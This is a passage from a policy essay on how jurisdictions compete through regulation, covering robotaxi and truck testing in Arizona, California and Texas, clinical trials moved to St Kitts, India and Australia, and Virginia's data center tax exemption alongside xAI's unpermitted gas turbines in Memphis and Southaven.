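Uber could easily avoid California's testing rule because it could test its cars on any suitable roads. A robotaxi service has to operate where its passengers are, so a company that leaves San Francisco for Phoenix gives up its San Francisco customers. For these services, a state's rules work much like market-access rules. California could be strict and still draw companies because it has two of the country's most attractive taxi markets and many of the industry's engineers. A smaller state with the same rules might have attracted few companies.

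Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, but could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. California's delay gave Arizona a head start of nearly three years in service, publicity and local experience. Companies seem to have started in Arizona and then expanded in California.

Tesla's choices fit the theory of regulatory arbitrage better. It launched its robotaxis in June 2025 in Austin, where it has its headquarters and where the state was not yet enforcing an authorization requirement. In the Bay Area it offered rides with a human in the driver's seat, and through the end of 2025 it had not applied for California's driverless permits. However, its Austin fleet was then only a few dozen cars, so California had lost an early trial, at least for a while, but not a large industry.

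Driverless trucks are the clearest case of business that California turned away. Its regulations excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from driverless testing, and the developer Aurora began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Freight companies can avoid California far more easily than taxi companies, which have to operate where their passengers are. In April 2025 California's DMV proposed rules that would let heavy trucks begin testing. It may have been responding to competition from other states or catching up with the technology. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that by August 2026 driverless trucks were meeting public wariness and lawsuits as states wrote rules for them.

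### The case for Arizona's approach

Defenders of light rules can point out that about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them also leads to deaths, although nobody can identify the victims. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation made a version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, introducing automated cars when they were just 10 percent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

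The crash record since then has helped their side. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles through September 2025, show 91 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. In a 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars over 25.3 million miles.

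Waymo employees took part in all of this work, and the results depend on how they estimate human crashes, many of which are never reported to the police. The gaps are still too large to dismiss for that reason. Deaths are harder to compare because a small difference in the number of fatal crashes would change the result. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than two deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles.

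Arizona deserves some of the credit for Waymo's driverless service, which the company developed on the state's wide, sunny suburban roads. Arizona took the early risk, and people in other cities later benefited from what Waymo learned. This is the reverse of spillover harm, so a state that considered only its own residents might allow too little testing.

The defenders also argue that Arizona never left developers free of consequences. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, lost its permission to test, and sold the self-driving division in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Stricter reporting rules can also backfire. The NTSB noted criticism that California's disengagement reports may encourage a developer to let the software keep driving when it should hand over control, because fewer disengagements look better.

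These are good arguments for allowing driverless cars, but weaker ones for allowing them without review. Waymo runs similar technology in Arizona and California, so its low crash rate in Phoenix is mostly evidence about Waymo rather than about Arizona's rules. Permits matter most for careless developers, and Arizona hosted a careful one, Waymo, and a careless one, Uber. The RAND argument doesn't apply to Uber's tests, because it concerns cars that are already safer than human drivers. Uber's prototype could not reliably recognize a woman with a bicycle, and the lawsuits and suspensions came only after it had killed her.

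No available data show whether states with stricter rules have had safer tests. The NTSB found in 2019 that no comprehensive study had examined whether state regulations worked, and it warned that California's and Pennsylvania's might not be the best. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes nationwide, but the reports omit the miles each fleet drove, so they can't be used to calculate each state's crash rate. A fair comparison would also have to account for differences in roads, weather and companies. Cars tested in San Francisco meet far more pedestrians than cars tested in a Phoenix suburb, so a simple count of crashes would make California look worse than Arizona, which has looser rules.

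### A federal rule for driverless cars

NHTSA already controls one part of the market. A car without a steering wheel or pedals does not meet the federal standards, so its maker needs an exemption wherever the car operates. In July 2026 the agency approved Zoox's plan to deploy 5,000 such robotaxis, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA News Updates*. That month the Trump administration was also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such requirements would fill the gap that let Arizona and California adopt different rules.

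In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have made the performance of automated driving systems a federal matter and left registration, licensing, insurance and traffic law to the states, but the Senate never passed it. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 revives the idea. It would require developers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and would raise the number of exempt vehicles a manufacturer can sell each year from 2,500 to 90,000. A House subcommittee approved the bill in February 2026 and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee.

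The bill relies on preemption, in which national law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress has also considered this method for state AI laws. States could no longer set their own performance standards, so they could neither attract developers with weaker ones nor demand more than the federal government does. Mandatory safety cases would give the public in Arizona more protection than it had in 2018, provided that NHTSA examined them, which it did not do with the voluntary assessments. The bill is less attractive for California, whose officials took Cruise's cars off the road 22 days after the crash. A court might have to decide whether a suspension like that regulates how the software performs or only who may use the state's roads.

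## Clinical trials moved abroad

Drug companies were moving risky tests across borders long before Uber sent its cars to Arizona. An American company can give a new medicine to its first volunteers in Melbourne, run larger trials in Poland and Peru, and then apply to sell the drug at home. Uber's cars were no longer subject to California's testing rules once they left the state, but a drug company that runs its trials abroad still needs the regulator in the country where it wants to sell the drug to accept the results.

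Companies usually test a drug in three phases. In phase 1, they look for safe doses in a small group, often of healthy volunteers, which may include the first person ever to take the drug. In phase 2, they check whether the drug works in patients with the disease, and in phase 3, they test it in a much larger group. American officials now worry most about losing trials to other countries in phase 1, when a small company with little money has to decide where to begin testing.

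### Permission, protection and data

A company that wants to start a trial in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application (IND) with the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, explains that federal law bans unapproved drugs from interstate commerce and that an IND is an exemption from the ban. The ban does not extend to other countries, so a company needs no IND for a trial that takes place entirely abroad.

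A second set of controls protects the participants. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews the plan and monitors the trial. Doctors must obtain informed consent and report injuries, and local law determines what an injured participant can claim. When a company moves a trial to another country, that country's committees, hospitals and courts become responsible for these protections.

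The third control is the regulator's decision to accept or reject the data, which a company cannot avoid by moving its trial abroad. The FDA requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective before anyone can sell it in the United States, wherever the evidence comes from. This is a market-access rule, and few drug companies can afford to give up American customers. But it mainly protects the Americans who will later take the drug. The FDA can refuse data from a trial that mistreated its participants, but only after the mistreatment has happened.

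Most of the physical harm from a trial stays in the host country, because the volunteers usually live there. In the earlier example of two states, this gave the host a good reason to be strict. The main harm to other countries is bad data, which can lead their regulators to approve an unsafe drug. The FDA's review is meant to catch bad data, but it comes too late to help the participants, so they are in most danger when their own government fails to protect them.

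### What the FDA can check

The US rule on data from foreign trials conducted without an IND, 21 CFR 312.120, took effect on October 27, 2008. Under FDA guidance, such a trial can support an application only if it followed good clinical practice, an international standard for running trials and keeping records. An independent ethics committee must have approved the trial, and the participants must have given informed consent. *International Clinical Trials*, Ayalew's presentation for the FDA, adds that the agency must be able to validate the data by inspecting the site. If an application rests on foreign data alone, the results must also apply to American patients and medical practice, and the investigators must be recognized as competent. If a trial breaks the rule, the FDA will still examine the results but will not count the trial as support for a drug.

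The company submits evidence of compliance after the trial, including the investigators' qualifications and a record of the ethics committee's oversight. The inspector general warned that the FDA may not know about some early trials while they are under way.

The 2008 rule, FDA's *Human Subject Protection*, also replaced a requirement to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles, with a requirement to follow good clinical practice. Health advocates objected that this weakened ethical protections, according to Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized*. Later versions of the declaration restrict the use of placebos when a proven treatment exists, and the FDA did not adopt that restriction. On the other hand, inspectors can check consent forms and committee minutes more easily than they can check whether a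 trial followed a principle.

The inspector general examined the drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, that the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year. Of 121 applications with usable information, 97 (80 percent) contained data from foreign trials, and 10 contained only foreign data. Foreign sites enrolled 78 percent of all participants, though the share would be about 69 percent without a single Swedish trial of almost 83,000 people. Western Europe accounted for 58 percent of the foreign participants, so most foreign research did not take place in poor countries with weak regulators.

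FDA inspectors visited 45 of the 6,485 foreign sites, or 0.7 percent, and 102 of the 5,459 domestic ones, or 1.9 percent. They went to 20 of the 72 countries involved. They visited no sites in Peru, which had 13,628 participants, the fourth-largest enrollment of any country. Reviewers said they chose sites mainly for their high enrollment, so the inspections covered a larger share of the data than these percentages suggest. Even so, a doctor at a typical foreign site had little reason to expect an inspection.

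Newer figures show more inspections but not whether coverage has improved. Ayalew counts 6,671 inspections in the United States and 1,825 abroad between the 2012 and 2022 fiscal years, a foreign share of 21 percent, compared with 31 percent in the inspector general's sample. The two counts cover different sets of inspections, but they give no sign of a shift toward foreign sites. Ayalew's figures also omit the number of sites, so they cannot be used to update the 0.7 percent figure.

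The data rule influences companies more than one would expect from the inspection rate. A company that has spent years on a drug could lose its application if the FDA rejects the data from a major trial, so it will pay for monitors and careful records. This incentive exists only if the company plans to submit the data.

### Injections on St Kitts

In 2016 William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, injected about 20 people with an experimental herpes vaccine at a house on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. The vaccine contained a live, weakened form of the virus. Most of the participants were Americans who already had herpes and flew in for three injections. Halford and his company, Rational Vaccines, had no investigational new drug application (IND) with the US Food and Drug Administration, and no ethics committee had reviewed the trial. The government of St Kitts and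 Nevis said afterwards that nobody had asked its permission. Kaiser Health News brought the trial to wide attention in August 2017, two months after Halford died.

The FDA's data rule did not protect these participants. Because the trial had no ethics committee, its results could not support an application to the FDA, but Halford could still give the injections. He could also use the results to seek investment, which did not require the FDA's approval. In 2017, investors including a fund backed by the billionaire Peter Thiel put several million dollars into Rational Vaccines. Three participants sued the company in 2018, saying the injections had made them ill.

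The island's government had little to gain from the trial and little reason to look for it, since the people at risk were visitors. But Kaiser Health News also reported that Halford had injected people in hotel rooms in Illinois in 2013, where American law applied. He seems to have been willing to break the rules anywhere, and moving to an island with no active reviewer made that easier.

### India tightens its rules and loses trials

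India had many patients, English-speaking doctors and low costs. In 2005 the government made it easier for foreign companies to run trials there by allowing phase 2 and phase 3 trials at the same time as in other countries. Previously, companies had to finish a phase elsewhere before they could begin it in India. By 2010 the national regulator was approving about 500 trials a year.

Several scandals followed. In 2009 the American nonprofit PATH began a project that vaccinated more than 20,000 girls in two Indian states against human papillomavirus. Seven of the girls died. Government investigators thought the vaccines had probably not caused the deaths, but they found that the wardens of school hostels had signed many of the consent forms in place of the girls' parents.

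In 2013 India's health ministry told the Supreme Court that 2,644 people had died during trials of 475 new drugs between 2005 and 2012. It attributed 80 of these deaths, about 3 percent, to the trials. Patients in trials of cancer or heart drugs often die of the disease, so the total is a poor measure of safety. The figure of 80 is also uncertain, because the doctors who ran the trials and the companies that paid them strongly influenced the decision about what caused each death.

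On paper, India's procedure was stricter than Australia's is today, because a company needed permission from the national regulator as well as approval from an ethics committee. But a parliamentary committee reported in 2012 that the regulator was badly short of staff and had approved 31 drugs in less than three years without any trial on Indian patients. Ethics committees did not have to register with the government, and officials rarely inspected them.

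A health rights group, Swasthya Adhikar Manch, petitioned India's Supreme Court over clinical trials in 2012. In January 2013 the court put the country's top health official in charge of approving trials of new drugs. Within weeks the health ministry issued rules that required companies to pay for injured participants' medical care and to compensate them or their families. The ministry also required ethics committees to register. Later that year the court held up most of 162 trials that the regulator had already approved, so that officials could review them again, and required doctors to record consent on video.

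Officials also adopted a formula for compensating deaths, which multiplied a base of 800,000 rupees (about $13,000 at the time) by factors for the participant's age and health. The health factor ran from 0.5 for a terminally ill patient to 4 for a healthy volunteer. The family of a terminally ill patient over 65 would receive 400,000 rupees, and the family of a healthy teenager up to 7.36 million. Companies objected more to the definition of a trial injury than to the amounts, because it included harm from a placebo or from a drug's failure to work. Companies run trials partly to find out whether a drug works, so the definition made them liable for harm from an ordinary result.

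Approvals fell to 262 in 2012 and 107 in 2013, and the US National Institutes of Health suspended about 40 trials in India. More than half of the decline came before the new rules took effect, so they cannot explain all of it. Public anger, the court case and a more cautious regulator had probably already begun to discourage companies.

The government then relaxed some of the rules. In 2014 it limited compensation for failed drugs and placebos to cases where participants had not received standard care. In 2015 it restricted video recording to vulnerable participants in trials of new kinds of drug. The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019, which the ministry presented as a way to promote research, gave the regulator 30 working days to decide on drugs developed in India and 90 on other drugs. If the regulator does not respond within the 30 days, the company can treat the Indian drug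 as approved. The 2019 rules kept the compensation formula and the registration of ethics committees.

India's tightening of its rules in 2013 is evidence against a race to the bottom, since the government accepted a loss of trials to protect participants. The later easing fits the theory better, because officials wanted the trials back, but India did not return to its 2010 rules. Swire distinguishes laxer rules from worse ones, and India's new rules were laxer but not necessarily worse, because the government mostly dropped provisions that had penalized companies for running ordinary trials.

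### Australia's notification scheme

Australia has attracted trials with a much simpler procedure, the Clinical Trial Notification scheme, which dates from 1991. A company that wants to run a phase 1 trial goes through these steps:

1. It sets up an Australian subsidiary or hires a contract research organization, a firm that runs trials for drug companies, to act as the trial's legal sponsor.
2. The sponsor sends a human research ethics committee the trial plan and an investigator's brochure, which sets out the existing evidence on the drug.
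3. The committee reviews the science and the ethics together, including the animal data, the proposed doses and the manufacturing. It can meet the sponsor as often as weekly to work through problems.
4. The hospital or clinic agrees to host the trial, using a standard national contract.
5. The sponsor notifies the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, through a short online form. The regulator does not evaluate the proposal, and the trial can begin.

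To change a dose or admit different patients later, the sponsor generally needs only the committee's agreement. The regulator can still stop a trial, and some high-risk biological products need its approval in advance.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants the United States to adopt a similar system, compared the two countries in IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026):

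| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| From choosing a drug candidate to the first dose | About 26.5 months | About 19 months |
| National regulator | Reviews an IND within 30 days | Receives a notification |
| Ethics review | Usually starts after the FDA's review | Runs together with the scientific review |
| Contracts with trial sites | A separate negotiation with each site | Standard agreement |
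| Cost of a phase 1 trial before tax relief | $1.4–6.6 million | $1.2–2.5 million |
| Trials per million people, 2022 | 8.5 | 18.5 |

Companies that run trials in Australia instead of the United States save most of that time before they submit any forms. IFP estimates that lighter demands for manufacturing data alone save 6 to 9 months. American law applies commercial manufacturing standards to every drug. The FDA has said its detailed regulations do not apply in phase 1, but its guidance is vague, so companies do extra tests to be safe. Australia formally exempts phase 1 drugs. The two countries' written rules are otherwise similar, but they differ in what reviewers expect and what companies fear reviewers might expect.

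Advocates often quote more dramatic numbers. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Phase 1 Trials* (2026), a brief from a January 2026 meeting on early trials, puts the Australian start-up time at less than 70 days. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan for speeding up American trials, repeats that figure and reports that American companies take an average of 380 days between asking the FDA for a first meeting and submitting an IND. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 70 days begin when the company has a final trial plan, while the 380 days include much of the earlier laboratory and manufacturing work. The gap of about seven and a half months in IFP's timeline is a fairer estimate, though IFP based it largely on interviews with people in the industry.

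Starting a trial seven months earlier matters a great deal to a small company. IFP reports that a typical biotechnology company has about two years of cash and spends roughly $2 million a month. At that rate, seven months are worth about $14 million, several times the cost of the trial.

The Australian government also subsidizes trials. Companies without revenue can claim a refundable tax offset of 43.5 percent on research spending, so a company that spends $2 million on a trial can receive $870,000 in cash even if it owes no tax. IFP puts Australian costs at 28 percent below American ones before the offset. If every dollar qualified, a trial that costs $100 in the United States would cost $72 in Australia and about $41 after the refund. The offset makes it hard to attribute Australia's success in attracting trials to light regulation alone. In return for the subsidy, Australia gets business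 for its hospitals and research firms, and its patients can try new drugs early.

North American biotechnology companies now sponsor 42 percent of Australia's phase 1 cancer trials, according to IFP. Australia hosts more trials per person than the United States, but it had only about 26 million people in 2022, so its total is still much smaller, at roughly 480 trials compared with about 2,800.

### How safe is the Australian system?

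IFP says Australia has hosted over 18,000 trials since 2006 and sees no sign that they were less safe than American ones. The DCRI brief credits the country with a "remarkable safety record". Neither cites a study that compares injuries in similar trials in the two countries. Across that many trials, frequent serious injuries would probably have drawn attention. But the absence of a scandal doesn't show that the two systems are equally safe, especially since serious injuries in phase 1 trials are rare everywhere.

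It is hard to judge a country's system for reviewing trials by its accidents. Two of the worst in recent decades happened in Europe. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure after taking an experimental antibody. In the French city of Rennes in 2016, a trial of a painkiller killed one volunteer and put others in hospital. National regulators had reviewed and approved both trials, which supports the defenders of Australia's system. But such accidents are so rare that a country could go decades without one even if its ethics committees were merely adequate.

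Many people who endorse the Australian model stand to gain from it. IFP's timelines are based on interviews with biotechnology executives and investors and on a few published sources, most prominently the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026). The biotechnology industry's trade association paid for the meeting behind that report, according to the foundation's *Enhancing Early Drug Development in the United States*. Contract research organizations, biotechnology companies and investors also took part in the DCRI meeting.

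Firms that sell trial services have a commercial interest in how the United States regulates early trials. *From Research to Care* (Parker, Canter and colleagues, 2026), a discussion draft from a separate Duke institute, explains that the Australian model relies on experienced contract research organizations to keep phase 1 trials safe. It proposes that the United States certify such organizations and let third parties oversee lower-risk trials, which would bring the firms business and authority. Mark McClellan, a co-author, discloses that he is a director of Johnson & Johnson and advises a life sciences investment firm. *Early Stage Policy Priorities* (2026), from the firms' trade body, ACRO, makes a similar request. It asks for an IND process that matches the level of review to the level of risk, and cites growing global competition.

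These interests matter more for claims about safety than for claims about speed and cost. Executives who have run trials in both countries know how long they waited and what they paid. They are less reliable judges of whether volunteers were equally safe, because they saw few injuries in either country and would benefit from concluding that they were.

Australia's system shows that the number of official approvals is a poor measure of oversight. In 2010, India required a national permit, but its review was weak. Australia requires no such permit for most trials, but its ethics committees question the science, its hospitals are responsible for what happens on their premises, and its research firms have decades of experience. The government has delegated review to people who can do it. Arizona, by contrast, required no application when Uber arrived to test self-driving cars, and it gave no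 committee or hospital the job of reviewing the tests. The competence and independence of reviewers are also a concern when AI models are evaluated before release.

A country that copied only Australia's short form could end up closer to St Kitts. It would also need committees that understand toxicology and can refuse a sponsor without losing their funding. Even in Australia this independence is not guaranteed, because committees can charge commercial sponsors for reviews and sponsors can often choose which committee to use. A committee known to be slow may lose work to another, so committees could end up competing for sponsors as jurisdictions do. Publishing each committee's rejection rates and injury reports would help outsiders tell whether this is happening.

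### The United States responds

American officials first considered making it more expensive for drug companies to hold early trials abroad. The companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and Congress has to renew those fees by September 2027. On November 6, 2025, the agency told industry negotiators that companies would pay more for drug programs without a phase 1 trial in the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad*. Industry representatives replied that the fee system might not be the best tool for this, according to minutes published by the FDA. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that by April 2026 industry had persuaded the agency to replace a proposed $10 million penalty for holding first trials abroad with a $2 million discount for holding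 them in the United States.

The administration's August 2026 proposal would halve the application fee for companies that include data from at least one early trial anchored in the United States after October 1, 2027. Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026) cites an analyst who expects Congress to renew the core of the fee agreement but is less sure about the discount.

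The discount is unlikely to change many decisions. *For PDUFA VIII, the Most Valuable Incentive May Be Time*, an opinion article in BioSpace, values it at about $2.3 million and notes that a company would receive it only when applying for approval, years after choosing where to hold the first trial. That is little more than one month's spending for IFP's typical company. About 90 percent of new drugs never reach the market, so a company starting phase 1 might reasonably value the discount at around $230,000. Australia offers a larger refund on a $2 million trial, whether or not the drug succeeds, and also saves the company months.

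The administration's other response is meant to save time. HHS launched Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026 because, it said, other countries were designing their rules to "lure early-stage clinical investment away from the U.S." Governments rarely describe regulatory competition so plainly while changing their own rules. Among other changes, the agency has clarified what manufacturing data it needs before phase 1. For example, a company needs evidence that the drug will stay stable for the length of the trial, but many had been submitting more than six months of data. The FDA (2026) estimates that asking only for data suited to phase 1 can save companies 6 to 12 months.

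The FDA also borrowed from Australia in its Expedited IND Pilot. "Qualified research institutions", such as academic medical centers or contract research organizations, help companies prepare the IND. The FDA reviews each part as it is ready, and the 30-day clock starts when the last part arrives. The FDA (2026) announced the final design on September 15 and gave companies until October 30 to apply. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, the pilot focuses more on the work before the 30-day review than on the review itself.

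Officials justify the changes mainly by pointing to China. HHS reports that China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021, and that China registered over 7,100 trials of all kinds in 2024, 39 percent of the global total. *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, which Mikhail wrote as a senior FDA official, says phase 1 trials take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation TrialBlazer to strengthen clinical trials* gives averages of 17 months or more in the United States and seven months in China, and puts costs 32 to 52 percent lower in China.

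The DCRI brief adds a security argument, warning that American companies that run early trials in China give Chinese firms a close look at new drugs, which those firms can copy and improve. If American capacity then declines, China might one day restrict access to important medicines. The brief compares this risk with China's dominance in rare earth minerals and electric vehicles.

China is a serious competitor in drug development, but that does not show that U.S. safety rules are driving trials abroad. The trial counts include trials that Chinese companies run at home on their own drugs. HHS also cites the $137 billion that global companies spent in 2025 to license drugs and other assets from China, but a company that licenses a Chinese drug is buying a discovery, which faster American trials would not have produced. The DCRI brief names no case in which a Chinese firm copied a drug after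 hosting its first trial. HHS admires China's speed but notes that some of China's doctor-led trials involve trade-offs in oversight and quality control.

Mikhail argues more persuasively for reform on the grounds that the FDA is less able to oversee safety when trials move overseas. If dropping a requirement that does little for safety keeps a trial in the United States, the volunteers keep the FDA's protection. A government can therefore increase the share of trials it supervises by loosening a rule. The argument works only for requirements that add little to safety, and it weakens with each one the agency drops.

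The United States could also protect participants abroad without loosening its own rules. The DCRI brief recommends that the FDA ask for patient-level data and rigorous consent records from foreign trials, and arrange inspections or certify sites in "countries of concern" in advance. Parker and colleagues also want more inspections of foreign trials, partly through agreements in which regulators accept each other's findings. A company could not avoid these measures by choosing another host country, but they would cost the FDA money and would apply only to companies that planned to sell in the United States.

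So far the American reforms have mostly removed work that the FDA never formally required, and the agency can still stop any trial. IFP wants Congress to go further and let the agency rely on qualified research institutions to judge whether a trial may proceed. That would raise the same problem of independence that Australia's committees face, but more severely. Mikhail suggests that an institution in the pilot could also run the trial sites, to save time after the FDA's decision. The same institution could then advise a company on its application, recommend the application to the FDA, and earn money from the trial that follows. The pilot has conflict-of-interest requirements, and the FDA still makes the final decision. If Congress removed that decision, volunteers would depend much more on those requirements for protection.

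## Data centers: tax breaks, pollution permits and the 2026 reversal

American states have used both money and light regulation to attract data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, much as Australia has done with clinical trials. Many states give up tax revenue, and some regulators have let a company run polluting equipment without the usual permit. Auditors can calculate how much a tax break costs the host's treasury, and competition over taxes can waste public money without making anyone less safe. Letting equipment run without a permit costs the treasury nothing but exposes residents and people in neighboring states to harm.

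### How a sales-tax exemption works

Most of the money spent on a data center goes to equipment, mainly servers, which companies usually replace about every five years. In most states a business would pay sales tax on these purchases. Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has exempted them statewide since 2010.

A company that buys $200 million of servers for a building in Northern Virginia, where the sales tax is 6 percent, would normally owe $12 million. Of that, $8.6 million would go to the state and the rest to local and regional governments. With the state's data center exemption, the company owes nothing. If it replaces the servers at the same price after five years and again after ten, it saves $36 million in all. To qualify, it must generally invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage. These terms come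 from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the state legislature's auditor.

Virginia's legislators did not foresee how much their data center tax exemption would cost. According to Cardinal News (2026), they wrote the first version in 2008 to help a rural county compete for an Apple data center. Apple chose North Carolina. When Virginia later extended the exemption statewide, officials listed its cost as "unknown". In the 2025 fiscal year it saved companies $1.9 billion, about twice as much as two years earlier. Plautz and Tomich (2026) report in *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts* that Texas's exemption cost $14.6 million in 2014–2015 and that the state's lieutenant governor expects it to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029.

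### What Virginia gets in return

JLARC estimates that the state recovers 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar of exemption, compared with 41 cents for its average incentive. Every $1 million of exemption adds about 84 jobs and $6 million in income to the wider economy. But about four fifths of the jobs the industry supports come from construction, and a typical finished data center has around 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors.

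The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives a much higher return of $1.70 for each dollar, mainly because it includes local taxes, which make up about two thirds of the revenue. Its figures for state taxes alone work out to 53 cents on the dollar, close to JLARC's estimate. Counties gain the most. Loudoun County, the center of the industry, gets 31 percent of its revenue from data centers and has cut its real estate tax rate.

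The return also depends on how much of the building would have happened without the exemption. The department expects investments from the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years to produce $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, while companies avoid $3.2 billion in sales tax. Without the exemption, Virginia's governments would have collected both amounts, about $8.6 billion, if all the investment had still come, and $5.3 billion if 62 percent of it had. The exemption therefore raises revenue only if it attracted more than about 38 percent of the investment.

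JLARC's 2019 review put that share at 90 percent, and the department still uses the figure. If it is roughly right, state and local governments together gain much more than they lose. The calculation leaves out some counties' additional tax breaks and the costs of pollution and new power lines. It also relies on investment figures reported by the companies, which nobody independently checked.

### Whether exemptions change where companies build

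JLARC concedes that nobody can determine precisely how much the exemption matters. Data center companies regularly rank tax exemptions among their top reasons for choosing a site, but they have a financial incentive to tell a state auditor this. Moore (2026), in *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, reports that opponents cite signs that much of the construction would go ahead without tax breaks.

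The locations of existing data centers offer some indirect evidence on whether tax exemptions attract them. California and northern New Jersey are the only major American markets where companies pay sales tax on servers, and both are small for places so close to technology firms and Wall Street. Expensive land and electricity could also explain their size. Northern Virginia had an early internet exchange, a dense fiber network and the federal government as a customer well before it had an exemption.

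Tax breaks may matter more for AI than for cloud services. Cloud services need computers near their users, but a company can train a model far from any city, so a rural county can compete if it has high-voltage lines and enough flat land. Even then, a ready site may matter more than a tax break. JLARC found that Microsoft chose Mecklenburg County, which had failed to attract Apple, primarily because officials had already identified a suitable site.

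A company has the most bargaining power before it builds a data center. Afterwards it cannot move the building, but it can spend its next server budget in another state.

Virginia was the seventh state to adopt an exemption, and by 2024, 34 states had one, including every state that borders Virginia. An exemption gives a state little advantage once all its rivals have one, but a state that repeals alone may lose projects. The incentives are similar to those in the earlier example of two states and one test program. If all the states dropped their exemptions together, companies would still need to build somewhere, and most would pay the tax. Counties compete in the same way. A data center with $150 million of computers would pay between $0.4 million and $10.8 million in local equipment tax over five years, depending on which Virginia county it chose.

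### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, runs its chatbot Grok from data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, near the Mississippi border. It wanted electricity sooner than the grid could supply it, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers.

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires a permit before anyone builds a major new source of pollution. Most plants of this kind count as major if they could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The applicant must use computer models to show that the plant will not raise air pollution above federal limits. It must also install the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment before the state decides. States run this system under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves.

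In spring 2025, environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines from the air at xAI's first data center in Memphis, and none had a permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines. The civil rights group NAACP and a local organization appealed, and the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal six to one in December, according to the online timeline *Wiki/Primary documents*.

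By then xAI had turbines running across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second Memphis data center. According to the timeline, the company wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans on July 25, 2025, and installed the first three turbines a week later. The regulator told xAI that it needed no permit because the turbines were "mobile" (on trailers) and would run for less than 12 months. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that the company brought in 18 turbines that August and had 46 by May 2026 and 69 by July. xAI did not have to tell the regulator when it added more.

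On July 30, 2026, the regulator set dates for xAI to retire the turbines but let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. xAI had requested the extension because its 41 permanent turbines were delayed. Unlike the temporary turbines, the permanent ones have a permit, which Mississippi officials approved despite overwhelming public opposition, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The exemption let xAI run its computers for about a year while it waited for the permitted plant.

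The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in federal court in April, alleges that the 27 turbines then on site could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and can aggravate asthma. This figure is for potential emissions, not measured pollution. At that rate, four turbines would pass the 250-ton threshold. The number of turbines has since more than doubled, and the plaintiffs' estimate has risen to over 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

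The nearest homes are half a mile from the turbines and an elementary school is about a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP. One NAACP member who lives within a mile wears earplugs at night because of the noise. According to the complaint, people in Tennessee breathe the emissions too. *Downwind and Out* estimates that 50 to 85 percent of coal plants' emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Trailer-mounted turbines lack the tall smokestacks of coal plants, so people near the Southaven site probably receive a larger share of its pollution than people near a coal plant do.

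Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. That investment helps explain why officials were accommodating, but there is no good evidence that Mississippi undercut Tennessee. Regulators in both states accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit. They interpreted a federal law generously rather than changing their own rules, much like the lax enforcement Konisky and Woods found in their studies of mining and air pollution.

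### The courts and the federal government

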